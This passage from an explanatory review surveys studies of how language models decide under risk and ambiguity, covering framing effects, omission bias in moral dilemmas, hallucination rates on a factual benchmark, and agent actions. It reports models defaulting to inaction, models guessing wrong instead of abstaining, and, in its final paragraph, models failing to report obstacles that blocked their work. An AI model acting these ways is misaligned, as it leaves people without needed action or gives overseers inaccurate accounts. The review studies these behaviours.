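Rewording a prompt can change a model's choice even when the probabilities stay the same. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that all seven models it tested gave different advice when a prompt described outcomes as losses instead of gains, though the size of the difference varied widely. In a follow-up with three of the models, the average shift in risk-taking was 0.363 both with fixed templates and with conversational paraphrases. Repeating the same prompt produced much less variation.

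A larger study, *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), gave 82 models a voting dilemma that set individual interests against group interests. Each model answered two logically equivalent versions 20 times. The models chose option B in 4.3 percent of the trials with one version and 68.8 percent with the other. With framing effects this large, a single Ellsberg prompt can't establish a model's general attitude to ambiguity.

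In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini remained conservative almost regardless of how risky the environment was or how few resources it had. The paper suggests that this may be a fixed policy more than a response to circumstances. Because the paper concerns risk, it doesn't show how Gemini would treat unknown odds.

### Bias towards inaction

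Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 that language models show it more strongly than people do. Their evidence came from 13 pairs of moral vignettes. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 218 pairs and 13 models.

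In one pair of scenarios, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to put it down humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to tell the friend to do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. A model that answers "no" both times consistently chooses inaction, even though the deer is left to suffer in the first version and dies quickly in the second.

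The table gives results for nine of the models.

| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
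| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Lee and colleagues count every pair of "no" answers as omission bias, but a model that answered at random would say "no" twice in a quarter of cases and "yes" twice in another quarter. The difference between the "no" and "yes" columns is therefore more informative than the "no" column alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leans clearly towards inaction, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash lean towards intervening. In each of the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model gave two "no" answers less often than the smaller one.

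These rates are higher than they would be for typical dilemmas. Lee and colleagues started with 657 pairs and had a language model answer each one in the role of five moral philosophers. They kept the pairs on which the simulated philosophers consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Across the first eight models tested, the average rate of double "no" answers was 30 percent on the selected pairs and 17 percent on a random sample of all the pairs. For five further models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, the averages were 16.6 and 7.5 percent.

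The design also can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no", because "no" always means doing nothing. A double "no" isn't always a mistake either, because an agent that followed maximality, found the two outcomes incomparable and did nothing by default would give the same answers.

*OMIT the Action* is only indirectly connected with ambiguity. Its prompts state what will follow from each answer, so they don't test whether unknown probabilities make language models more passive. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found in 1990 that ambiguity about a vaccine's risks made people more reluctant to vaccinate.

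Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts that might reduce the bias. These are the averages for the first eight models:

| Prompt | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Argue against a tentative answer | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
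| Imagine the default reversed | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Thinking step by step halved the rate of double "no" answers, but only about half of that reduction came from more consistent answers, and the rest came from models intervening both times. Asking a model to imagine the reversed default nearly doubled the bias. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model has given a tentative "no", its later reasoning tends to justify that answer.

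Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, varied how long seven models reasoned about questions without settled probabilities, such as one-off forecasts and open-ended dilemmas. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by 17.3 percentage points (95 percent interval 7.7 to 25.5), while questions with definite answers showed no such drop. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized and larger models, less certain in the two frontier models, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. Accuracy on an open-ended dilemma depends on what the scorer counts as a good answer, so this is weaker evidence than a similar drop on factual questions would be.

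### Guessing and abstaining

A model that doesn't know a fact can guess or admit ignorance. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer.

The hallucination rate is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, answers 236 wrongly and declines 164, its hallucination rate is 236 ÷ 400, or 59 percent. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the same rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The October figures for the Google and Anthropic models in the table below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is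 the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Greater knowledge doesn't make a model more likely to abstain. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, yet it guessed on most of the rest. A year earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model but a hallucination rate of 88 percent. The test has changed slightly since then, but probably not enough to explain the fall from 88 percent to 4 percent in Google's models. Google probably changed how its models respond to questions they can't answer, which suggests that developers have considerable control over this behavior.

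The scoring also gives models an incentive to abstain when unsure. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test contributes 10 percent of a model's overall score on the firm's index, and one minus the hallucination rate contributes 5 percent. A model that switched from always abstaining when unsure to always guessing would lose 5 points, and its guesses would have to raise its accuracy by 50 percentage points to make up the loss.

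A low hallucination rate is not evidence of ambiguity aversion. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, an agent with a precise credence abstains when it puts its chance of being right below 50 percent, while a maxmin agent abstains when the lowest probability in its range is below 50 percent. The hallucination rate can't distinguish the two because it doesn't measure what the model believed about its chances. It also doesn't predict how a model would act where doing nothing can cause harm.

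### From answers to actions

Most choices in these tests were hypothetical, and models can detect this. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to choose between receiving $20 and $30, its written reasoning included the possibility of answering "Indifferent" because an AI can't receive money. The model then chose the $30. A model's answer about an imaginary urn may therefore reflect its prediction of what the questioner wants, or its training data about a famous puzzle, more than how it would act with real tools.

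*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) examines a more practical decision, in which models had to accept or decline contracts for tasks they might fail. This required them to estimate their own chances of success. They generally accepted when their estimate was above a consistent threshold, roughly as an expected-utility maximizer would. This suggests that they can act on a precise credence even when nobody has told them the odds. But the experiment asked for a single estimate, so the models could not express a range.

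In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An agent that finds a file missing can carry on with an assumption or stop and tell someone, which is a practical version of the choice between guessing and abstaining. These tests measure whether the agent behaves properly and reports honestly. To measure its attitude to ambiguity, they would also have to vary how much it knew about the odds while keeping the stakes the same.
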